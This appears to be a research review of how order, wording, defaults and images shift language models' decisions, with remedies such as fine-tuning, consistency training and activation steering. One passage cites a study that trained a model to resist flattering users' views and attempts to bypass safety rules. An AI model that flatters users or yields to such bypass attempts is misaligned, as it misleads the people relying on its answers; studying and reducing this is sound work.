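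GPT-4o also copied the findings of real research. Its λ was 1.79 after it read the abstract of a meta-analysis that reported strong loss aversion, 1.04 after one that reported almost none, and 1.09 without an abstract. But the prompt had told it to answer using only the information in the abstract, which is close to asking it to copy the findings.

In all four experiments, the prompt described what people do, which the prompt in an ordinary framing experiment doesn't. The results therefore show that models can copy people, but not that copying causes the usual framing effects. A better test is to change a famous problem and see whether the effect remains. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tested gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, on both the disease problem and invented logistics failures with the same structure. The framing effect was close to zero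 unless the prompt named the effect under study. When it did, the effect was larger in the invented scenarios than in the disease problem. Recalling the published answers alone should have produced a larger effect in the disease problem, so gpt-oss-120B seems to have produced the effect because the prompt named it.

In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), loss wording raised the probability that the decision model Jev gave to the risky option by 34 percentage points in the original scenario, as it would for people, but lowered it by 11 points in an edited one. If Jev had learned a human attitude to losses, loss wording should have raised the probability in both scenarios, so its response apparently depended on details of the text.

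*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) compared models that shared their pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text, with models that shared their later instruction tuning. It found that pretraining did more to shape the pattern of biases. This is consistent with models imitating biases in the text, but it doesn't establish imitation as the cause, because pretraining also teaches a model nearly everything else it knows.

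### Misreading the payoffs

In long documents, position matters largely because models fail to retrieve relevant facts. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) tested separately whether models could retrieve a fact and whether they could reason with it. When retrieval failed, reasoning was much less accurate for facts in the middle of the text, but when retrieval succeeded, position hardly affected the accuracy of some models, including Llama 3.1 70B.

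Misreading is a weak explanation for position bias on a two-line menu if the model always chooses the better portfolio when one is clearly better, because that shows it can read both lines. Misreading is a more plausible explanation when the model has to read a list of 100 past payoffs or a blurred screenshot.

Order can also affect what a model notices in material it can understand. In *Tampered ML* (2026), Claude models compared a research design with a version that contained a planted flaw. They often chose the sound design when the two were shown in one order but not in the other. For these cases, a separate model checked the explanation given with the correct answer. Claude Opus 4.6 had identified the flaw in 92% of them and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 76%, so the models reached most of these correct answers by detecting the flaw rather than by luck.

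### No firm preference

When an agent has only a weak preference between options, a small bonus for the first slot can determine which one it picks, as in Buchanan and Foster's mirrored menus.

The models do have preferences of a sort. A model that favors portfolio X over Y and Y over Z should also favor X over Z. The open-weight models did so at least 96% of the time, and Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate of any model, at 86%. The strength of their preferences was much less stable. When Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was worse than the other two, the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other changed in every model.

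The index for this effect corresponds to a shift of about 2.7 logits in Gemma 4 and 0.16 in Llama 3.1 8B, but these shifts aren't directly comparable because Llama's logits barely respond to the portfolios in the first place. Dividing by κ converts the shifts into expected return, giving about 1.8 percentage points for Gemma 4 and 4.2 for Llama. By that measure, the extra portfolio disturbed Llama's preferences more.

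Imitation also seems to matter most when nothing else settles the choice. When Yechiam and Tarabeih had GPT-4o judge all six coin tosses together instead of one at a time, the reported behavior of other people changed its answers only for the toss with an equal gain and loss.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers have tried to find the point at which presentation starts to affect a model's answer. Hwang and colleagues used a method called the logit lens, which converts a model's internal state after each layer into token scores, as if that layer were the last. They measured how far a change of wording moved the gap between the option that the model had originally chosen and the alternative:

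Δ = (original − alternative, new wording) − (original − alternative, old wording)

The cases in which the decision flipped became separate from the rest in the middle to final layers of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. When the new wording stressed short-term consequences, words such as "immediate" and "instantly" also gained weight in Mistral.

The last layers had to differ, because the researchers sorted the cases by whether the final answer had changed. The early layers did not differ, which is more informative, although the logit lens is less reliable there.

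To show that an internal signal causes a choice, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the choice changes too. People tend to bet less after a loss they have actually taken than after one that exists only on paper, and *Representation Without Control* (2026) tested whether a similar distinction drives a model's bets. The experimenters could read from the model's internal state whether the prompt described an outcome as final. But when they changed this signal, the model took no more or less risk, so the signal wasn't driving its bets.

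The evidence for position is stronger. *One Bias After Another* reports that removing a direction related to position from the internal states of reward models significantly reduced position bias in three of them. The experiment identifies a cause inside those reward models, but not inside the chat models that make choices.

### Trained to reason, or asked to explain

The experiments on reasoning seem to contradict each other. Ge and colleagues found that the order of the prospects and whether outcomes were described as gains or losses strongly affected the choices of conversational models but hardly affected those of frontier reasoning models.

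Some open models come in both a conversational and a reasoning version, which allows a closer comparison. The table shows how strongly a difference in value affected the choice, according to the researchers' fitted formula. The formula limits these numbers to between 0.01 and 1,000.

| Pair | Conversational, gains | Conversational, losses | Reasoning, gains | Reasoning, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
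| Qwen2.5 7B | 57 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 403 |
| Qwen3 30B | 56 | 0.01 | 726 | 1,000 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 215 | 121 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The conversational Qwen models chose almost at random between losses, so they would have done badly on a test of consistency between gains and losses even without any special attitude to losses. The reasoning versions responded strongly to value for both gains and losses.

Ge and colleagues conclude that training for mathematical reasoning explains the difference between models. They saw no systematic effect from the later stages of Olmo's training, and suggest that the difference between its two versions arises in the first stage of fine-tuning. This is a good hypothesis, but three pairs of models and three pairs of prospects are too few to establish a general rule.

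Buchanan and Foster got nearly the opposite result when they asked four non-reasoning models to explain their reasoning before choosing. The bonus for the first slot, α, became larger in three models and changed sign in the fourth. A larger α would not matter if κ had grown by the same proportion, because the preferences would also be stronger. The last two columns therefore show α/κ, the extra expected return, in percentage points, needed to offset the bonus between portfolios of equal risk (R).

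| Model | α, direct answer | α, after explaining | κ, direct answer | κ, after explaining | α/κ, direct answer | α/κ, after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 2.63 | 0.039 | 0.182 | 4.5 | 14.4 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.38 | 1.52 | 0.098 | 0.237 | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.72 | 2.13 | 0.249 | 0.260 | 2.9 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.30 | −1.14 | 0.311 | 0.608 | 1.0 | −1.9 |

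Explaining their choices made all four models respond more to the portfolios themselves, but the effect of position grew faster. Being listed first influenced Llama's choice as much as 4.5 extra percentage points of return without an explanation and 14.4 with one, on menus where returns ranged only from 2% to 18%. Buchanan and Foster suggest that the written reasoning may justify the bias, or may itself make the choice depend on how the text happens to begin.

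Ong's study of pictures suggests the opposite. Three open models played the prisoner's dilemma after seeing an irrelevant picture of kind or selfish people, with and without an instruction to think step by step. The table shows how much more often they defected after seeing selfish people.

| Model | Direct answer | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 8.3 points | 2.2 points |
| Pixtral 12B | 9.5 points | 0.7 points |
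| LLaMA 3.2 11B | 0.3 points | −2.7 points |

The pictures had almost no effect on Qwen and Pixtral once they reasoned. They had no effect on LLaMA when it answered without reasoning. Ong suggests that reasoning made LLaMA more sensitive to the picture, but when it reasoned step by step, its defection rates after kind and selfish pictures did not differ significantly.

The instruction to reason also changed how the models played. Qwen defected in 30% to 38% of rounds when it answered directly and in 57% to 60% when it reasoned. The instruction included "Theory of Mind and planning ahead" as well as step-by-step thinking, so it may have changed the models' strategy as well as how much they reasoned. Ong did not test the instruction on the colored payoff matrices.

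The results are easier to reconcile if we distinguish training from prompting. A model trained on mathematics has learned to work out an expected payoff and act on it. A conversational model asked to explain may write a plausible argument for an answer it already leaned toward. Ge and colleagues found support for this when they varied the kind of explanation they requested. Asking for a one-sentence explanation moved most conversational models closer to maximizing expected payoff, but asking for a mathematical one often moved them partway back. Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse with either kind. More than half of the reasoning models barely changed.

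How well reasoning prevents these effects also depends on the type of distraction. A picture of a selfish stranger is irrelevant to the payoffs, so reasoning about the payoffs can reduce its influence, as Ong suggests. The influence of option order is harder to remove, because the model has to discuss one of the options first.

The amount of reasoning also matters within one model, so training isn't the whole explanation. In Cherep and colleagues' basket game, GPT-5 accepted fewer defaults when it reasoned more.

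### Choices that depend on taste

Reasoning best protects a choice from the effects of presentation when a calculation can settle it. In one of Ge and colleagues' pairs of prospects, the expected payoffs are 33.00 and 32.64. These are close enough that if a model only estimates them roughly, the order of the prospects may determine its choice. Calculating the expected payoffs gives a clear answer in either order, provided the model's goal is to maximize them.

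That answer is only right for someone who wants to maximize expected payoff. Consider a portfolio with a 6% return and a 10% standard deviation, and another with a 10% return and a 29% standard deviation. Under Buchanan and Foster's formula, the second is better at a risk aversion (β) of 0.004, and the first is better at 0.006. If the prompt doesn't give the investor's risk aversion, a reasoning model can't calculate it and has to assume a value. Its choices will be consistent only if it assumes the same value each time. If its reasoning starts with safety when the safer portfolio is listed first, and with growth when the other is, the order will affect the choice through the reasoning.

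Explaining their choices did not lead Buchanan and Foster's four models to a common attitude to risk. The estimates of β fell in Llama and Ministral, rose in Gemma 2 and Qwen3, and still ranged from 0.0039 to 0.0097. We would expect this if no value of β were correct.

Other tasks show a similar contrast. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on questions whose answers appeared at different positions in a set of documents, and reasoning models performed more evenly across positions than other models did. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) had models write multiple-choice questions and recorded where they put the correct answer, though the task gave no reason to favor any position. Reasoning versions were somewhat less biased than their non-reasoning counterparts, but the bias remained substantial, and DeepSeek-Reasoner was among the more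 strongly biased models.

Advice on personal decisions has no single correct answer either. In Zhang and colleagues' study, gain and loss wording changed the advice of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both reasoning models. The disease-style scenarios in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* would be an even harder test for such models, because in half of the scenarios the options have equal expected value, so calculating it doesn't favor either one.

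Presentation can change a reasoning model's choice even when one option is correct. The Claude models in *Tampered ML* wrote out their reasoning and still chose differently when the order of the two research designs was swapped. Even when they chose correctly in both orders, several thought longer and reported less confidence if the sound design came second. Finding a flaw in an experiment takes judgment, with no formula to apply as there is for comparing two gambles.

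The newest models, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8-Flash, all favored certain letters or positions in Kim and colleagues' pictures of shelves in November 2026. They answered without a reasoning step, so the results do not show whether reasoning would have prevented this. An experimenter could give current reasoning models two versions of Buchanan and Foster's mirrored menus, one that states the investor's β and one that asks only which portfolio the model prefers. If position affected choices only in the second version, the missing preference would be the cause. If it affected choices in both, the models would be failing to carry out a calculation that the prompt had fully specified.

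## When is it a mistake to respond to presentation?

Description invariance is the rule that equivalent descriptions should lead to the same choice. The rule is easiest to defend when the person who writes the description profits from the choice, and harder to defend when the writer knows more than the agent and wants to help.

### The case for strict invariance

Suppose an online store lists the same headphones twice, at $100 and at $102, with the same delivery date, and a shopping agent treats whichever listing comes first as if it were $3 cheaper. For a $100 product, $3 is close to the largest discount that first place was worth to the price-sensitive models in Buecheler and colleagues' experiment. If the $100 listing comes first, the agent compares $97 with $102 and pays $100. When the store swaps the listings, the agent compares $99 with $100 and pays $102. The swap earns the store an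 extra $2 per order, or $20,000 over 10,000 orders.

Buchanan and Foster worry about a worse case, the money pump, in which an agent's preferences run in a circle and a trader charges it for every step. They found few such circles, but only looked after removing the effect of position, which a trader has no reason to do. Suppose the same agent owns product X and likes product Y just as much. A trader lists "swap X for Y for a $2 fee" first and "keep X" second. The $3 bonus for being listed first outweighs the fee, so the agent swaps. The trader then offers the reverse swap in the same way. After two trades the agent owns X again and has lost $4. A rule against paying to undo a recent trade would stop this, but it wouldn't stop the store from overcharging for the headphones.

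Invariance also matters for choices that depend on taste. If the principal never specified how to balance risk and return, we can check only whether the agent chooses the same balance when the presentation changes, rather than whether that balance is correct. Buchanan and Foster argue that a model can reason well and still reveal no stable preference. If the principal can't predict what the agent will do under a new display, they don't really know what they have delegated.

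### What a speaker's wording reveals

Strict invariance assumes that two equivalent descriptions give the agent the same information. *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (Sher and McKenzie, 2006) argues that they often don't, because speakers do not choose their words at random. Two statements are logically equivalent if each is true whenever the other is. They are information equivalent only if a listener can infer nothing relevant to the choice from which one the speaker used. Sher and McKenzie hold that only information equivalent descriptions have to lead to the same choice.

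The argument follows from Bayes' rule. Let C be a fact that matters to the listener, and suppose that speakers are more likely to use description A when C is true than when it is false. Then hearing A makes C more probable than hearing the alternative, B, would:

If P("A" | C) > P("A" | not C), then P(C | "A") > P(C | "B")

Sher and McKenzie's *Framing Effects and Rationality* describes experiments that support the idea that a speaker's choice of words carries information and that listeners use it. In one, people rolled a die with black and white sides six times and reported the result. When each color came up three times, 83% reported the number of black results if black was the rarer color on the die, compared with 36% if it was the more common one. People tend to mention whatever is more frequent than they expected. In another experiment, people more often handed over the cup that had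 started full when asked for "a half-empty cup" than when asked for "a half-full cup".

By the same logic, a doctor who mentions a treatment's "20% mortality rate" instead of its 80% survival rate gives some evidence that mortality is higher than usual, so a patient who doesn't know the usual rate has reason to worry more. Once the doctor states the usual rate, the wording adds no information, and a framing effect that persists is harder to justify.

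The disease problem is less clear. In an unpublished experiment, Sher and McKenzie gave people full descriptions of both programs, asked which one they preferred and had them describe the programs to a committee. Of those who preferred the sure program, 81% described its outcome as lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. If a listener initially considers the two preferences equally likely, the word "saved" raises the probability that the speaker prefers the sure program to 0.81/(0.81 + 0.48), or about 63%. The word "die" lowers it to about 27%. But most participants described the gamble in mixed terms, as a chance of saving everyone and a chance that everyone dies, which the original problem doesn't do. Sher and McKenzie say the evidence is too limited to tell how much of the effect this inference explains.

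An agent can also learn from its user's wording. In the startup scenario from Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a user who writes that there is "a 40% chance that it will not" succeed may be expressing doubt. That doubt could help the agent judge how much risk the user wants to take, but it isn't evidence about the startup.

### Defaults as advice

A default can work like a recommendation. In *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults*, McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006) ran four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving. When being an organ donor was the default, people were more likely to infer that policymakers thought everyone ought to be a donor. People also took the default for a retirement plan as implicit financial advice. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that these inferences are only part of why defaults work.

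A replication, *People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options*, added a version with no default. People still drew conclusions about the policymakers' attitudes, and they saw a default of not enrolling as closer to no default than a default of enrolling was. People therefore probably infer less about those attitudes from a default of not enrolling.

A new employee who accepts the pension plan their employer selected may be taking sensible advice from someone who has studied the options, but a traveler who accepts the insurance an airline has added to the basket is probably not.

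### When is position evidence?

Suppose a buyer has to choose between X and Y, which cost the same, and has no idea which is better. In this market, sellers list their better product first 60% of the time. If X comes first, the probability that X is better is

P(X better | X first) = (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.6

If the better product is worth $10 more to the buyer, X is worth 0.6 × $10 − 0.4 × $10 = $2 more than Y on average. A buyer can therefore reasonably pay up to $2 extra for X, but one who pays $3 extra is giving its position too much weight. Position should also matter less to a buyer who knows more. If reviews had already made the buyer 90% sure that Y was better, seeing X in first place should only reduce that to about 86%.

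The inference works only if the buyer lacks relevant information. The two headphone listings were for the same product, so their order could not indicate a difference in quality.

Inferring quality from order also fails if the two are unrelated. If a store shuffles its products, the better one comes first half the time, and the posterior probability that the first product is better stays at 0.5. The same is true if the store sells the first place and the better product is no more likely to win it. If worse products have higher profit margins and win the place 60% of the time, the posterior falls to 0.4, and the buyer should prefer the second product. An informative order may also stop being informative, because a seller who learns that agents will pay $2 extra for the first product has a reason to put the worse one there.

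People seem to adjust to such incentives. *Friend or Foe?* (Leong and McKenzie, 2018) had 73 pairs of students play a guessing game in which one student chose how to describe a quantity and the other guessed whether its reference point was high or low. When both earned points for a correct guess, the descriptions were informative and the guessers used them. When the first student earned points only for a wrong guess, the descriptions stopped being informative and the guessers stopped drawing systematically different conclusions from them. These competitive rounds always came second, so practice or fatigue may have contributed to the change.

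*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulated a market with an agent that doesn't adjust. Six sellers of varying quality competed on a platform, and a shopping agent chose by a formula that rewarded quality, low prices and prominent positions. When the platform ranked products by quality and only the sellers learned from experience, consumer surplus (the quality of the product bought minus its price) was 9.6% higher than in a market where nobody exploited the agent. This was because better sellers had more money to spend on persuasive descriptions, so better products tended to have more persuasive descriptions. When the platform learned too, it began to rank products by what sellers paid, and consumer surplus was 37.1% lower. Position bias alone accounted for a 29.4% loss.

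The simulation used no language model. Affonso wrote the bias into the formula and based its strength on Allouah and colleagues' experiment, so the 37.1% is not a forecast. The more useful finding is that the same bias did little harm when the ranking followed quality.

A "Sponsored" tag indicates that a seller may have paid for a product's position. In Allouah and colleagues' store, the tag reduced a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to about 9% for Claude Sonnet 4 and to about 8% for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. But their estimates imply that a tagged product in the top row would still have higher odds of being chosen than an untagged one in the bottom row: 3.0 times as high for Claude, 2.2 times for GPT-4.1 and 1.1 times for Gemini. If Claude and GPT-4.1 favored the top row only as a sign of quality, the tag should have removed more of that row's advantage. This comparison is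 rough because the researchers' formula assumes that the tag doesn't change the effect of position.

### Coordination games

In some games, an agent that ignores labels and order does badly. Suppose two agents each choose A or B without communicating, and each earns $1 if they match and nothing if they don't. Swapping the labels leaves the game unchanged, so an agent that ignores them has to choose each option with probability 0.5. Two such agents match half the time and earn 50 cents each on average, while two agents that always choose A earn $1 each.

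People often solve such problems using Schelling's focal points, as *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gives the example of going to the Eiffel Tower to meet someone in Paris, and distinguishes this kind of reasoning from picking the first answer that comes to mind. The difference matters when an agent meets a new partner, because an agent that picks A out of habit will match a copy of itself but never an agent that habitually picks B.

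Cobben and colleagues' benchmark includes a harder version, the battle of the sexes, in which both players want to match but each prefers a different option. Two copies of the same model matched 47% of the time on average, slightly less than the 50% expected if both chose at random. If both players saw the same names for the options, they could match every time by both choosing the first in alphabetical order.

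### Simulated people

A researcher who uses a model to predict human choices wants it to respond to presentation as people do. A model that gave the same answers to both versions of the disease problem would fail to predict the reversal that Tversky and Kahneman found.

Kim and colleagues apply this standard to simulated shoppers. A "SPECIAL" sign multiplied a product's simulated purchases by 1.40, compared with 1.37 to 1.54 for displays at two American retailers. The simulation should keep that response but not the models' preference for the letter A, because products in a real store don't carry such letters. Kim and colleagues estimated the letter preference and removed it. In tests using shelf photographs with the labeled products painted gray, this correction reduced how often Qwen3.8-Flash chose the first letter from 45.3% to 13.9%. An even choice among the letters would be 9.0%.

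The effect can also be too large for a model to stand in well for people. Llama 4 Maverick's gap between gain and loss wording was more than three times the average human gap. A model that reproduced the human gap would be a good substitute for human research subjects, but its owner might not want it to manage their savings.

### Ties in a market

A bias toward one of several identical options doesn't harm a single buyer, but it can matter in a market where many agents break ties the same way.

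Suppose 1,000 agents run on the same model and two sellers offer identical goods at $10. Each seller can fill 600 orders a day. If every agent takes the first listing, one seller gets 1,000 orders and has to delay 400 of them, while the other gets none. If each agent tosses its own coin, each seller gets about 500 orders and almost never more than 600. When every agent takes the first listing, first place is also worth 1,000 sales, so sellers may spend money on getting it instead of on lowering their prices.

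The size of this problem depends on how many buyers use models with the same habits. In Allouah and colleagues' store, Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time. The researchers shuffled the positions, so this difference comes from the models' product preferences, but it still illustrates how one model's habit can increase a seller's market share. Affonso adds that people respond to sales tactics in different ways, whereas sellers can all target the same model when buyers share one.

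Independent random choices solve the problem without making the buyers worse off. They would be the wrong solution in a coordination game, where agents benefit from breaking ties in the same way.

### Which features should an agent ignore?

*Evoked Reference Sets* notes that it is often hard to tell whether a change in context is irrelevant or provides information that a rational person would use. A practical test is whether the agent would still have a reason to respond to the change if it knew who made the change and why.

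| Feature | Ignore it if | It may count if |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The order is random or for sale, or the options have no hidden differences | Someone the principal trusts ranked the options by a relevant standard |
| Letters and colors | The agent is choosing only for its principal | Another player sees the same ones and both need to match |
| Default | The party that set it profits when people accept it | An informed adviser set it for people like the principal |
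| Gain or loss wording | The agent already knows the relevant facts and norms | A cooperative speaker may know something the text leaves out |

A response to presentation can pass the test and still be too large. In the example with the 60% rule, first place was worth $2, so an agent that paid $3 extra for it would be making a mistake.

The principal, or the developer on the principal's behalf, should decide whose rankings and defaults the agent should treat as advice. A patient might want an agent to trust the order of a hospital's list of specialists but ignore the order of products in an online pharmacy. The pharmacy shouldn't make this decision, because it could then gain the agent's trust just by writing "sorted by quality" at the top of the page.

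The agent often won't know who set the order. If it ignores an order that follows the 60% rule, it gets the better product 50% of the time instead of 60%, which costs the buyer $1 on average when the prices are equal. If it trusts an order unrelated to quality, it may pay $2 extra for no benefit, and a seller can cause that loss deliberately. An agent should therefore not pay extra for a product because of its position unless it has good reason to believe that the order reflects quality.

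## Can a model be trained to choose the same way under every presentation?

Fine-tuning can remove nearly all of a model's position bias on the kind of menu used in training. The most detailed experiment did not test its trained models on other formats, so it is unknown whether the improvement carries over. Some methods that leave the model unchanged also work well, such as rewriting every option in one standard form. With any of these methods, someone first has to decide which differences should not affect the choice.

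### Training toward a chosen attitude to risk

Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned two versions of Llama 3.1 8B by training it further on new examples. One was meant to be almost neutral toward risk (β = 0.0001) and the other more cautious (β = 0.0045). Both targets are less cautious than the original model, whose β is about 0.009.

For each menu, the training sets a target for the gap between the logits of the first and second options:

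target gap = κ(Δμ − βΔR)

As before, Δμ and ΔR are the differences in expected return and in R, the measure of risk, and κ is the number of logits per unit of utility. Suppose the first portfolio has an 8% return and a 10% standard deviation, and the second has 10% and 30%. Then Δμ is −2 and ΔR is 164 − 1,000 = −836. If κ is 1, the target gap is −1.92 for the near-neutral version and +1.76 for the cautious one. The near-neutral version should pick the riskier portfolio about 87% of the time, and the cautious version should pick the safer one about 85% of the time.

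The main penalty grows with the size of the error r, the difference between the actual gap and the target. It is r²/2 for errors of up to one logit and |r| − 1/2 for larger errors, which keeps a few extreme menus from dominating the training. An error of 1 logit gives a penalty of 0.5, and an error of 3 logits gives a penalty of 2.5.

### Penalties for inconsistent choices

Other penalties use the same formula for different kinds of inconsistency. When both labels describe the same portfolio, the gap should be zero, so the penalty applies to the gap itself.

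The mirror penalty applies to the sum g(m) + g(m′), where g(m) is the gap between the first and second slots on menu m and g(m′) is the gap after the two portfolios trade places. As in the mirror correction described earlier, the preference κΔV cancels out of the sum and leaves 2α, twice the bonus for the first slot. The penalty is therefore zero only if the model has no position bias:

| Slot bonus, α | Preference, κΔV | g(m) | g(m′) | Sum | Penalty |
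|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.4 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| 1.4 | 6.0 | 7.4 | −4.6 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, the model most often picks its favored portfolio in both layouts, so a test that checked only its more likely choice would find no bias. The mirror penalty still detects the bonus. However, this penalty can't be used alone, because a model with no preferences would also pass, as the last row shows.

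Adding a third portfolio that is worse than both of the others shouldn't change the odds between the original two, so another set of penalties applies when it does. If the gap between the original two is 1.0 logits without the third portfolio and 1.6 with it, the penalty for the 0.6 shift is 0.18. Buchanan and Foster show the three portfolios in all six orders and penalize deviations within each order as well as on average. If they penalized only the average, an error of +1 in one order could cancel an error of −1 in another.

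The remaining penalties discourage answers other than the permitted letters, circular preferences, and gaps that respond too strongly or too weakly to small changes in return or risk. The main penalty has a weight of 1. The mirror penalty has the largest weight of the others, 0.20, and the penalty for identical portfolios has 0.10. The training set includes the mirror of each menu, so a perfect fit to the target gaps would make the mirror penalty zero, but the extra penalties help because the fit is never perfect.

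### What the training changed

Buchanan and Foster tested both versions on portfolio menus that they had not used in training:

| Measure | Original model | Near-neutral version | Cautious version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated β | 0.0091 | 0.000087 | 0.00456 |
| Estimated κ | 0.039 | 1.001 | 0.719 |
| Reflexivity (identical portfolios) | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.987 |
| Stability when a worse option is added | 0.920 | 0.948 | 0.800 |
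| Transitivity (no circular preferences) | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.958 |

A reflexivity score of 0.987 means that the model gives its favored letter less than 51% of the time when the portfolios are identical. The attitudes to risk also came out so close to the targets that the differences don't matter in practice. Buchanan and Foster write that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but both fall outside the intervals calculated from their standard errors.

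Both versions became much more stable when the shift is converted into expected return, as before. It fell from about 4.2 percentage points in the original model to about 0.6 in the cautious version and 0.1 in the near-neutral one. The cautious version's drop in stability score, from 0.920 to 0.800, is misleading because the score measures the shift in logits, which grew from about 0.16 to about 0.41. Training made the model's logits respond far more strongly to the portfolios, so a larger shift in logits corresponded to a smaller one in expected return.

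When Buchanan and Foster trained the near-neutral version with larger values of κ, the stability score fell from 0.948 at κ = 1 to 0.857 at κ = 2 and 0.496 at κ = 4. Under the same conversion to expected return, the disturbance rose from about 0.10 to 0.14 and then 0.28 percentage points. Part of the drop in the score therefore comes from the larger scale, but the model did become less stable. The tradeoff is difficult because a larger κ also makes a model choose its favored option more reliably.

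An earlier round of training omitted the consistency penalties, so comparing the two rounds helps show what the penalties contributed. The cautious version already had a reflexivity of 0.997 without them, so they did nothing for its position bias. They raised its stability score from 0.587 to 0.800, but its transitivity fell from 0.999 to 0.958, and five of the 120 sets of three portfolios now produced circular preferences, which a trader could exploit. For the near-neutral version, reflexivity rose from 0.606 to 0.994 and stability from 0.355 to 0.948. However, the later round for that version also used a larger training set, more passes through it and a fixed κ, so the penalties may not account for all of the improvement.

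Training took 0.89 hours for the cautious version and 2.49 hours for the near-neutral one. None of the penalties compares two formats of the same menu, and Buchanan and Foster did not test the tuned models on their field list or reworded sentences. The original model's β fell by a factor of 60 when the field list replaced the sentences, so the tuned versions could behave quite differently with it too. The label A also came first in every layout, so the training could have removed the combined effect of letter and position on these menus without removing either one separately. For example, a model with a bonus of 1 for the first position and −1 for the letter A would pass every mirrored test but fail if B came first.

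### Training on the model's own answers

Buchanan and Foster's method requires a utility formula, which most decisions don't have. Consistency training needs only pairs of prompts that should receive the same answer. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan et al., 2025) tested two forms of it. The first trains the model to repeat its answer to a plain prompt when an irrelevant cue, such as the user's opinion, is added. The second trains the model's internal states on the two prompts to be more alike. Both made Gemini 2.5 Flash less susceptible to irrelevant cues. The experiments covered flattery of the user's views and attempts to bypass safety rules, but no gambles, games or purchases.

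This method can't be applied directly to menus, because neither order of two products is the plain version. Suppose a model prefers product X to product Y by 1.0 logits, apart from any effect of order, and adds 1.4 to whichever comes first. If the reference prompt lists Y first, the model favors Y by 0.4. Training it to give the same answer in the other order would make it consistent, but it would consistently choose Y even though it prefers X. The target should instead use both orders, for example by averaging the model's preference for X over Y across them.

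*Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi and colleagues, 2026), which *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* cites as an example of consistency training, trains a model toward the majority answer across several versions of a prompt instead of the answer to a single reference prompt. This should work better for menus if the versions include each order of the options equally often, but the paper tested it on standard language tasks, not on choices between payoffs. If a model misreads the payoffs in most formats, this training would also spread the mistake to the rest.

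### Steering the model's internal state

Developers can also change a model's internal state while it answers, without changing its weights. In May 2026, Hwang and colleagues tested one such method, VALIGN, on moral, medical, legal and personal dilemmas.

VALIGN begins with an instruction to set aside how the situation is presented and rely on core values. It then makes two changes to the internal state h, about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers:

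h* = h + s·w

h′ = h* − Σₖ (h* · vₖ)vₖ

The direction w comes from the model's state when it is asked which values guide its decisions, and s sets the strength of the push. The researchers found the directions vₖ by comparing the model's states on original and reworded scenarios. Some rewordings stressed immediate or distant consequences, and others made an option more or less vivid. The researchers kept the four directions that best captured the differences. The second equation removes everything in the state that lies along those directions. If urgent wording moves the state 3 units along v₁, the equation removes that movement, but it also removes any useful information along v₁.

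The table shows how often a change of framing changed the decision, averaged over the three kinds of framing.

| Model | No intervention | VALIGN | Instruction to be objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.6% | 13.2% | 50.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.9% | 18.2% | 52.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.3% | 21.1% | 53.1% |

Some of these changes would have happened with any rewording. Before any intervention, stories that stressed particular values flipped 21.3 percentage points more decisions than neutral paraphrases did, averaged across models. Stressing the near or distant future flipped 8.6 points more. Vivid wording flipped about as many decisions as paraphrases did, so when VALIGN reduced the flip rate for vivid wording by 2 to 4 points in each model, the reduction probably reflected more stable answers in general. Hwang and colleagues give the paraphrase baseline only for the unmodified models,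 so we can't tell how much of the remaining flip rate is due to framing.

The improvement is unlikely to be a side effect of disturbing the model, because adding random noise to the internal state increased flips in all three models. In another steering experiment, *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduced measured bias by 26% to 32% in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B by subtracting directions associated with bias. Disturbance could explain most of that reduction, because the learned directions reduced bias by only 1.6% more than random ones. Steering against judgment biases, such as the pull of an irrelevant number, also lowered Qwen's scores on other benchmarks by 19 percentage points, while Llama's fell by less than one point on average.

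### Telling the model to ignore the presentation

An instruction is the easiest remedy to try, but its effect is hard to predict. In Hwang and colleagues' experiment, asking for an objective evaluation raised the flip rate to just over 50%, about what random answers would give. Asking Qwen to reason step by step raised its rate to 58.3%, though the researchers limited the reasoning to 150 tokens. They note that such prompts often change the model's answers to the original scenario too, so the higher rates may reflect a general change in behavior more than greater sensitivity to framing.

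An instruction's effect can depend on where it appears. Hwang and colleagues also tested a general instruction to rely on values. When they put it in the system prompt, which sets a model's overall behavior, the flip rate fell by 7.8 points for Llama and 10.3 for Qwen, but only 0.9 for Mistral. When they put it directly before or after the scenario, the flip rate rose slightly for Llama and Mistral and fell by 3 to 5 points for Qwen.

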